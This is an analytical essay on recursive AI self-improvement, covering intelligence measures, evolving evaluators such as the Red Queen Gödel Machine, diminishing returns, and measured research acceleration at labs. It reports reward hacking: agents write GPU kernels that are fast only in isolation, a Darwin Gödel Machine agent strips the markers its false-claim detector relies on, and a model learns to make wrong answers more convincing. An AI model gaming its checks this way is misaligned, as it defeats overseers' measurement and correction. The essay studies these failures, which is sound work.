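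The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. For example, the usual answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, …" is 10, though Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simplest environment and 0.1 in each of the other two would score about 0.49. A second agent, with an expected reward of 0.5 in every environment, would score about 0.44 and rank lower. If the environments were weighted equally, the second agent would rank higher, with 0.50 against 0.37.

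The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and not everyone accepts them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to base intelligence on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Even this broad measure has a maximum. No agent can expect a reward above 1 in any environment, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1. In the example with three environments, it can't exceed 0.875. Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.

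No one can calculate a real agent's score exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says this makes the definition difficult to turn into a practical test. So although the definition answers the philosophical objection that general intelligence can't be a single number, it doesn't give a loop a score it could use to choose between two similar candidates.

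### Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

A maximum level of intelligence would not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. In 2012, Hutter examined the objection to his own theory that such a maximum makes an explosion impossible. He distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond human level, from an intelligence singularity, in which it becomes infinite in a finite time. A maximum score rules out a singularity, but it could be high enough above human level to allow an explosion.

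Hutter first considered a world containing only noughts and crosses. Perfect play is easy to learn, and after that a faster player is no more intelligent, so an intelligence explosion can't happen there. In a world of chess, perfect play is out of reach, but programs can get closer to it. Hutter gave perfect play a score of 1 and imagined programs whose score, *I*, approaches 1. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), an improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 becomes one from 10 to 100, and the rescaled score grows without limit as *I* approaches 1. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible for chess, because a program that scores 0.001 higher on it seems only slightly more intelligent.

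Small differences near the top might matter more in the real world. Hutter suggested that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage could decide which of them survived or held power. He compared this to sports, where a split second can decide who wins, but called the analogy weak.

How far people are from the maximum matters more than whether there is one. Hutter saw no good reason to think that people are close to it, since they are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and there is no obvious reason for the series to end with people. But he could not rule out that people are already nearly as good at achieving their goals as any agent could be. He thought machines might plausibly outperform people across a wider range of problems, and left open whether this would count as an explosion.

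Yudkowsky made a similar point more bluntly in his reply to Chollet. He called it a fallacy to argue that something is harmless because it has a limit, since a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

### What follows if people can replace the test

Chess supports the claim that no test has to be permanent. When draws made the old openings less useful, the testers found new ones. But even if people can always find another test, the system won't necessarily keep improving. The improver still has to find better candidates, someone has to pay for the trials, and the new test has to both tell versions apart and measure the intended ability.

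Limits can also come from outside the test. Ord lists several, including the available training data, the type of algorithm or computer chip, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. Any of them could stop progress well below the limits of intelligence itself. Better tests would help people notice such a limit but would not remove it.

Gains on a series of tests also may not add up. Suppose version B beats version A on one test, C beats B on a second, and D beats C on a third. D could be worse than A on the first test if the later changes undid the earlier improvement. Go has a similar circle, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the program that attacked KataGo, and that program beats KataGo. To rule this out, testers need to keep some of the old tests and run the latest version on them.

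An AI whose improvement is limited can still pass human level, as long as every limit lies above the best people. In checkers, the ceiling is perfect play, and programs passed the best people before they reached it. That can't happen in noughts and crosses, because people can already play it perfectly. Showing that intelligence has a maximum therefore doesn't by itself refute the argument that AI will become superhuman.

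A fixed test can hold a system at human level, however, if people supply the answers. Suppose experts write the answer key for 500 questions and get 15 wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 97%, while one that matches the experts' answers, including their mistakes, scores 100%, so the loop keeps the second system. This doesn't happen when the result can be checked directly, as with a finished game or a program's running time, because nobody has to know in advance how to win the game or speed up the program.

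### Reward hacking

A fixed test can hide real improvement once scores reach its ceiling. It can also fail while scores are still rising, through reward hacking, in which a candidate learns to exploit a flaw in the test. The higher scores may then not reflect real improvement, and making the tasks harder won't help if the same flaw remains.

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking in AIDE²'s agents on a type of task that had not been used to select them. Each agent had to write faster GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. While it worked, the agent could see its score, which was how much faster each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the code for training three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speed-up remained. A kernel that is faster only in isolation raises the agent's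 score without speeding up training.

They did this for 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The starting agent reward hacked in 55% of them, the incumbent after step 47 in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The human-engineered agent did so in 39%. The loop had never selected for less reward hacking.

With 38 combinations, these percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, which is moderate evidence of a real change. The final agent's advantage over the human-engineered one is only three cases, which could easily be luck. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that unseen data will determine the score, which may have helped, as may selection on private scores.

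Even after the drop, the final agent reward hacked in nearly a third of the cases. A loop that used the isolated speed test as its metric would have counted those kernels as improvements.

Zhang and colleagues reported a more blatant case with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They wanted its agents to stop falsely claiming to have used their tools, so they scored the agents with a program that looked for signs of such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the program used to detect false claims.

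The longer a loop searches, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the test. If each proposal has a 1 in 200 chance of exploiting it, the chance that at least one of 500 does so is about 92%. If a candidate gets a perfect score this way, a loop that accepts only higher scores will never replace it, and progress stops.

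## Letting the test change as the system improves

When too many chess games ended in draws, Stockfish's testers had to look for new openings. Self-play keeps a test useful without anyone having to change it, because the opponent gets stronger whenever the program does. Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a month. Against a fixed opponent that started as its equal, its expected score is 97% after six months and 99.9% after a year, which leaves almost no room to detect further gains. Against the previous month's version, its expected score is 64% every month.

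In this test, the opponent changes, but the rules for deciding who won stay the same, and they give the correct result for any game the programs might play, however unusual. If the program decided the result itself, a change that biased its decisions in its own favour would raise its score just as surely as a change that improved its play.

Scientific papers have no clear test of success like checkmate, so a loop designed to produce better papers usually relies on a model to evaluate them. That model may be too lenient to tell two writers apart, or too easy to fool. One response is to improve the evaluator along with the writer. This changes the criterion for success, whereas self-play in chess changes only the opponent.

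### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, first posted June 2026, later revised) describes a system whose test changes as it improves. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do too.

The system searches in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and its improver can edit itself, as in Hyperagents. Each version in the archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge them, and the improver. Only the code that runs the tests and records the scores stays fixed. When the task is to write scientific papers, the evaluator is a reviewer that accepts or rejects them, and the process works like this:

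1. The system freezes one reviewer. Until the next checkpoint, this reviewer grades the papers of every writer. The period between checkpoints is an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the improver also produces changed reviewers. The system scores these challengers on trusted labels, a fixed set of 100 human-written papers of which human reviewers had accepted half.
3. At the checkpoint, the system compares the challengers with the incumbent by a cautious estimate of their accuracy on the labels. The best one takes over, and a tie leaves the incumbent in place.
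4. If the reviewer has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers, the agents and any scores from other sources.

The cautious estimate of a reviewer's accuracy is the fifth percentile of the range that is plausible given its record. A challenger that has judged 9 out of 10 papers correctly gets about 64%, while an incumbent that has judged 80 out of 100 correctly gets about 73%, so the incumbent keeps its place.

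Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if the system re-scored everything at every checkpoint, it would add fewer than two evaluations for each original one, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + *n* is less than 2*n*. In practice, it re-scores an old version only when the search returns to it.

### Why old and new scores can't be mixed

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 60% of writer A's papers. A stricter reviewer then takes over and accepts 45% of the papers by writer B, a new version of A. The stricter reviewer would have accepted only 30% of A's papers, so B is the better writer, but a system that kept A's old score would rank A higher.

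If the new reviewer is instead more lenient, scores rise even though no writer has improved. Chen and colleagues call this criterion drift. Their survey covers 90 studies of recursive self-improvement. In 14 of them, the system can change its own evaluator, and eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

Iacob and colleagues tried the system without erasing outdated scores. The ranking of versions then hardly changed when a new reviewer took over, and as outdated scores accumulated, the system stopped replacing reviewers.

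Erasure makes scores comparable within an epoch but not between epochs, so no single curve can show how much the writers improved over the whole run. The trusted labels provide such a curve, but only for the reviewers. To compare writers across epochs, Iacob and colleagues took the best writer from each epoch and gave the papers those writers produced to a separate panel that did not change.

### Results on programming tasks

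DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks with hidden tests that check whether a solution works. In this experiment, the evaluator was a code reviewer that gave a second opinion on each solution. The baseline ran the same kind of search but used only the tests. On held-out tasks, the Red Queen system's best coder solved 82.1% and the baseline's best coder solved 75.0%.

The held-out set contains only 28 tasks, of which the Red Queen system's coder solved 23 and the baseline's solved 21. The paper doesn't report which tasks each coder solved. At best for the Red Queen system, its coder solved all 21 of the baseline's tasks and two more. Two equally good coders would produce a result at least that favourable one time in four. To bring that probability below 5%, the Red Queen coder would have needed to solve five extra tasks without failing any that the baseline solved. When the coders could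 reason for longer, the gap was two tasks at medium effort and one at high effort, but these results came from the same 28 tasks, so they add little independent evidence. On Polyglot, which has 166 held-out tasks, the scores correspond to 119 and 116 tasks solved. Each result also comes from only one search per method.

The reviewers' error rates also give reason to doubt that the moving evaluator caused the DeepSWE gain. The code reviewer had changed three times before the search produced the winning coder, and its accuracy on the trusted labels had risen each time. But every reviewer that took over during the run, except the last, accepted at least 82% of the solutions that failed the tests, so it could do little to guide the search. The last one accepted only 21% of failing solutions, but it took over after the winning coder was produced and also rejected most of the solutions that passed.

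If developing a reviewer did help, shared code may be the reason. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% changed both the coder and the reviewer or affected parts that they shared. For example, the first patch in the winning line redesigned the reviewer and rewrote the coder's instructions.

### Approval by a panel of models

The difference was much larger for scientific papers. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged every one. The table gives the percentage that each reviewer accepted.

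| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer, about five times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by people (Sakana) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Baseline system's reviewer | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen system's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

Chance in the judging can't easily explain the 17-point gain at similar cost. Even if the four verdicts on a paper always agreed, and so counted as one, the gain would be about 2.7 standard errors. It also doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer, since the average still rises from 25.7% to 42.0% without that row.

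But approval by these reviewers doesn't establish that the papers are good science. No person reviewed them, and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, so the reviewers may share the writers' blind spots. Acceptance isn't evidence of a new discovery either, because the writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers. Some changes in the winning line, such as a longer word target and a fix that recovered papers returned in the wrong format, could raise acceptance without improving the science.

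The reviewers also disagree so much that the average depends heavily on who is on the panel. Individual reviewers accepted anywhere from 5% to 86% of the best writer's papers.

### Whether the ceiling has moved or gone

The trusted labels never change, so they are a fixed metric too. The test that writers face can get harder, but only when a reviewer is replaced by one that does better on the same 100 papers. By Iacob and colleagues' own mathematics, there can be at most *N* replacements if each new reviewer has to get strictly more of *N* labels right than the last. Mistakes in the labels also matter, as they do in any answer key that people write.

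Replacing the reviewer did raise the test's ceiling, though. In one experiment where the reviewer stayed fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the papers used to compare writers, so its decisions could no longer be used to choose between them. When the reviewer was replaced along the way, the final one accepted about 90%, which leaves some room for improvement, but not much.

Iacob and colleagues accept that good labels keep an evaluator accurate but also confine it to the judgments they contain. Their reply is to add adversarial examples. When a new reviewer takes over, the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them:

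score = ½ × share of human-accepted papers it accepts + ¼ × share of human-rejected papers it rejects + ¼ × share of the pool it rejects

Suppose reviewer A accepts 80% of the papers that people accepted, rejects 92% of those that people rejected, and rejects 30% of the pool. Its score is about 0.71. Reviewer B's figures are 62%, 98% and 75%, so it scores 0.74 and replaces A, even though A agrees with people more often.

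Something like this happened in the experiment. The old reviewer's results work out to 38 acceptances among 50 held-out papers that people had accepted, and 4 among 50 that they had rejected. The new reviewer's work out to 31 and 1. The new reviewer was therefore less accurate on human papers, but it accepted human and machine-written papers at about the same rate, roughly 30%. The baseline system's reviewer, which agreed with people most often, accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. High accuracy on trusted labels evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of the papers a loop produces.

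The reply's weakness is that nobody checks the quality of the papers in the pool. The score assumes the old reviewer should have rejected every one of them, so if some were good, later reviewers get credit for wrongly rejecting them. Equal acceptance rates would be right only if the machine-written papers were as good as the human ones, and nobody has tested that.

There is some evidence that adversarial examples can make an evaluator more accurate. In an experiment on grading olympiad proofs, the grader agreed with human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs when the search used a pool of adversarial examples and on 58.8% when it did not. But a search with a fixed evaluator and no pool produced a grader that agreed on 65.7%. The proofs came from only 20 problems, so each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

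Adversarial examples can take an evaluator beyond the kinds of outputs it has labels for, but they add no information about which of the new outputs are good. In Go, the rules determine who won each new game, and applying them takes almost no computation. For papers, experts would have to read them or researchers would have to repeat the work.

### When evaluators share the same errors

A panel of several models looks like a safeguard, since one model might catch what another misses. Chen and colleagues work out what happens if it doesn't. They assume that the evaluator inside the loop has a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, and that the outside judge shares some fraction *λ* of it. Leaving aside random error,

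measured gain = true gain + *λ* × rise in the bias

Suppose a run raises the true quality of the papers by 2 points and the unearned credit for confident prose by 10. The evaluator inside the loop reports a gain of 12 points. An outside judge with half the bias reports 7, and one with no bias reports 2. Held-out tasks don't solve this, because the judge will overrate confident prose in new papers too. Using a model from another company may not solve it either, since different models can have the same bias. The only way to estimate *λ* is to compare the judge's scores with evidence whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as the results of running the code or the ratings of experts.

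The Red Queen system's proofs may be an example. Its best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three graders, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. But one grader had evolved alongside the prover, and it gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. Without that grader's scores, the prover's average falls to 4.03, slightly below the human-designed system's 4.08.

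Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems with known solutions. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered the problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length, and checked the answers against a key not used in training.

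The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing. When Zhou instead rewarded it for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed, so rewarding the model for the judge's approval had caused the gap to widen.

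Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share that Google's Gemma accepted rose from 76% to 92%, and even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree went from 44% to 55%. Training the model to satisfy the whole panel raised the panel's share to 73%, and a larger judge not used in the training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. When it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first, it still accepted 72%. The judge could already solve these problems, but seeing a plausible answer led it to accept wrong ones.

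This remedy needs a judge that can do the task itself and an answer that either matches the judge's own or doesn't. It helped less with code, where it made the smallest judge worse. It also doesn't fit scientific papers, which have no single correct answer for the judge to write down first. The problem is limited, though, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason at length and got 84% right, the gap was only about nine points. But a system that keeps moving on to harder tasks will keep meeting ones it often gets wrong, where the gap can be large.

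### Open-endedness

A system could also change what it works on. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that AI that is superhuman at a wide range of tasks must be able to keep making new discoveries, as human societies do. They don't expect this ability to come from collecting more existing text, which is finite. The system would have to produce and test new knowledge itself.

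They define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system produces. The products, which they call artifacts, can be anything from aircraft designs to successive versions of a Go program. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later artifact *T*, a still later artifact *T′* is harder to predict, so ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
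- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history always helps, so ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition because it offers nothing new once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, it fails the second, because past channels don't help to predict the next one. AlphaGo meets both conditions, according to Hughes and colleagues. Its successive versions surprised experts, who could learn from each one and still be surprised by the next. But AlphaGo could do this only in Go, where the rules keep the search manageable. AdA, an agent that learned a huge variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world, was more general, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

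The argument is convincing about what a superhuman AI must be able to do, but weaker about how to build one, because an AI could pass human level after a finite number of improvements on tasks that people had chosen, and become capable of open-ended discovery as a result. The definition also doesn't require the artifacts to be correct or useful, so a series of false theories could qualify if each was surprising and the earlier ones helped to predict the later ones.

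Later research supports this second concern. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured the novelty and effectiveness of machine-learning solutions produced by AI agents. It found 92 attempts that were in both the most novel fifth and the least effective fifth. When agents kept refining their novel approaches, the typical change in effectiveness was zero. The agents used models such as GPT-5, which are now old. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes a definition that includes value. Under this definition, an environment is open-ended if an agent can keep doing better only by acquiring information at a rate that doesn't fade to zero.

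Generating useful tasks has proved harder than learning from them. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes the learning as fairly well understood and the generating as an open problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that when language models train on questions they have made up, the early gains often collapse. One reason is that questions with new wording can require the same reasoning as before. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the question-writing part of one such system, AZR, was critical to its improvement, but that the original model still limited how well the system could reason. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes training models to write tasks at the edge of what a second model could learn, but the second model stayed fixed. How to train both together without instability remains an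 open question.

Harder tasks can help when they are scored reliably. Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk, and in some runs the researchers put growing obstacles in the robot's path. They then tested whether the agents could write rewards that taught the robot to jump, using the simulator to measure every jump. All five runs with obstacles succeeded, compared with three of five without. The sample is small, and people designed the obstacles.

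*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) notes that Hughes and colleagues' definition describes how an open-ended system behaves but not what makes it behave that way. The paper argues that, to behave this way, a system has to expand the set of concepts it can represent, and that a "verifier gap" limits how far it can expand them.

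## Whether gains shrink or speed up

Even with a perfect test, a self-improvement loop can stall below human level if each improvement is smaller than the last. A small difference in how quickly the gains shrink can determine whether the system ever passes that level.

### A simple model of shrinking and growing gains

Suppose the first round improves a system by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later round gains *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on. As long as *r* is below 1, the total can never exceed a fixed limit, however many rounds the loop runs:

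limit = first gain / (1 − r)

The limit is 10/0.2 = 50 points when *r* = 0.8, and 10/0.3, or about 33 points, when *r* = 0.7. If the best people are 40 points above the starting system, the loop passes them when *r* is 0.8 but not when it is 0.7. Neither case is an explosion, since each gain is smaller than the last.

If *r* is 1, every round adds 10 points and ability rises in a straight line. If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last and ability grows exponentially.

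| *r* | Total after 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Passes 40 points in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 32 | 33 | never |
| 0.8 | 30 | 45 | 50 | round 8 |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 300 | round 5 |
| 1.1 | 46 | 159 | 1,645 | round 4 |

Early results are weak evidence of which row a real loop is in. After three rounds, the totals for *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.8 are 21.9 and 24.4 points. If these were percentage points on a benchmark, telling them apart reliably would take thousands of tasks.

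A new idea can also raise *r* for a while, and *r* can fall as the easy improvements run out. Stockfish's recent versions have each gained about 45 to 50 Elo points, which looks like an *r* close to 1, but people and donated computers supplied the effort for every round.

The model also measures progress by round rather than by month. Suppose *r* is 0.8, the first round takes ten months, and every later round takes 70% as long as the one before. The gain per month then rises by about 14% with each round, so progress over time accelerates right up to the limit. But the total still can't exceed 50 points, and all the rounds together take only about 33 months.

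### Felten's argument from chess ratings

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. His post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy included a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings, which had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, since the 1980s. Over the same period, computing power had doubled about every 18 months, a roughly million-fold increase, and Felten said that algorithms had improved at a similar rate. So exponential improvement in computing power and algorithms had produced only linear growth in the programs' ratings.

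*The Curve of Capability*, an essay from about 2010, describes the same pattern. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points in chess. Go programs built on handwritten knowledge gained nothing from faster computers, but once programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, each doubling also added a roughly constant number of rating points in Go.

Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. In his example, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. Suppose each round's gain in points equals the base-2 logarithm of the machine's level. A machine at level 1,000 gains about 10 points in a round, and one a thousand times more intelligent, at level 1,000,000, gains only about 20. Over a time *T*, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is barely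 faster than linear growth.

Felten acknowledged that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he found it "very plausible". He concluded that the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion, which is a fair answer to Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be one.

In Felten's case, however, the gains never shrink, so *r* stays slightly above 1 as it falls towards it, and the system eventually passes any fixed level, including the human one. Chess programs' ratings likewise rose in a straight line past the world champion's and kept rising. Felten's argument therefore counts against gains speeding up, but not against the system passing human level.

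Another reply is that the shape of the chess curve depends on the scale. Because Elo is logarithmic, a straight line in Elo means exponential growth in the ratio of points won to points lost. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points, ten doublings add 500 points and multiply that ratio by about 18, while computing power grows 1,024-fold. Measured by this ratio, the programs improved exponentially over time, though much more slowly than their computing power. Elo may be the natural measure of chess skill, as Felten called it, but nobody has a natural measure of skill at designing AI, so the shape of the chess curve can't settle how that skill grows.

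Chess also lacks the feedback that the argument for an explosion depends on, because a stronger chess engine doesn't design faster chips or write its own successor. The rating curve shows how well outside inputs turned into playing strength, whereas in recursive self-improvement each improved system helps build the next.

### What a trial costs when the change is to training

How fast a real loop can go depends partly on how much computation each trial takes. Testing a changed harness only requires running an existing model on some tasks, while testing a change to the training recipe requires training a model with it first.

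Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a GPU can sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 GPUs busy for about 29 days. Comparing two training recipes takes two runs, so no laboratory could test hundreds of changes that way.

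Researchers therefore use much smaller runs as stand-ins, though even these take a lot of computing. OpenRSI, a project that tests how well AI agents can improve real training recipes, lists 18,432 GPU-hours per run for a task with models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A single GPU would need more than two years for one run.

The OpenRSI task is a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size. Researchers train the series once with the old recipe and once with the new one, then check whether the new recipe's advantage holds as the models grow. Suppose the new recipe reduces errors by 2% at the smallest size, 1% at the next and 0.5% at the largest. The advantage halves at each step, so it would probably be negligible in a full-sized model. If it stayed at 2% throughout, the new recipe would be much more likely to improve a full-sized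 model.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of its error is the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08. Researchers often convert the loss to "perplexity", which would be 8 here because the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

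Loss gives the loop a precise metric that takes little compute to measure, but it covers only part of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and be useful as an assistant. OpenRSI's example task for this stage uses 20,864 GPU-hours per run.

Small runs can also mislead in both directions. A change may help small models but not large ones, just as Stockfish's developers found that terms tuned on short games weakened the engine in very long ones. A change that helps only large models is a worse problem for the loop, because it would fail the early tests and nobody would discover its benefit.

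### Whether computing power limits the loop

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in models' abilities, but also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a better algorithm reduces the computing power needed for the final training run, but researchers need computing power to run the experiments that find it.

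People disagree about what this means for a loop in which AI does the research. On one view, limits on computing power mean that AI can accelerate research only slightly. Suppose a project takes 30 days, of which people spend 10 thinking and writing code and 20 waiting for experiments. An AI that does the thinking and coding ten times faster cuts the project to 21 days, making it about 1.4 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only make the project 1.5 times as fast.

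Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model with no such ceiling, in which

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Ten times as much labour then makes discovery about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. Returns diminish steeply, but adding labour always speeds up discovery.

The disagreement is about whether thought can replace experiments. A researcher with far more time to think could catch bugs before starting a run, choose more informative experiments, or learn more from small runs. AI can also reduce the computing time experiments need, for example by writing faster GPU kernels. The 20 days of waiting will shrink too if these savings keep growing, but not if every good idea needs at least one large training run to confirm it.

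In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the rapid growth in the use and output of the company's agents, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### Research speed at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

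The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

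Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to the dispute over computing power.

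Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. This matters because a single jump could come from one good idea, while a lasting increase in speed suggests a change in how research is done.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers train models on this kind of task, so rising scores don't show that the models are getting better at everything AI research requires. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for a similar reason.

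Even if METR's estimate is right, it describes only one increase in speed. Research that runs at twice the old rate for a year produces two years' progress in one. A single doubling doesn't show whether that progress would make research faster again the following year.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much more Anthropic's researchers would have to contribute to produce the doubling. Progress comes both from their ideas for better algorithms and from larger training runs. Suppose better algorithms used to contribute 6 units of progress a year and larger training runs 4. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to contribute 16 units to double the total from 10 to 20, about 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because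 the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

In Cotra's model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from using the company's internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are uncertain, because the tenfold estimate depends on the assumed square-root relationship and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

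In the same model, further acceleration would be hard. With the numbers above, progress at four times the old rate would need 36 units from algorithms, six times as many as at the start. That would take 36 times the original labour, and more if ideas get harder to find. AI might well supply this labour, since people can run more copies of it and run them faster. But each increase in the rate of progress needs much more labour than the last, so AI's contribution has to grow very quickly to keep progress accelerating.

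A small controlled experiment comes closer to comparing an earlier improver with a later one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

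Everyone started from the same script and had the same working time, as in a swap test, so an easier starting point can't explain the advantage. But both improvers included people, and running time is unusually easy to measure. In AIDE²'s ignition test, where people did none of the rewriting, the evolved agent showed no clear advantage.

### Task completion at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up report from November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

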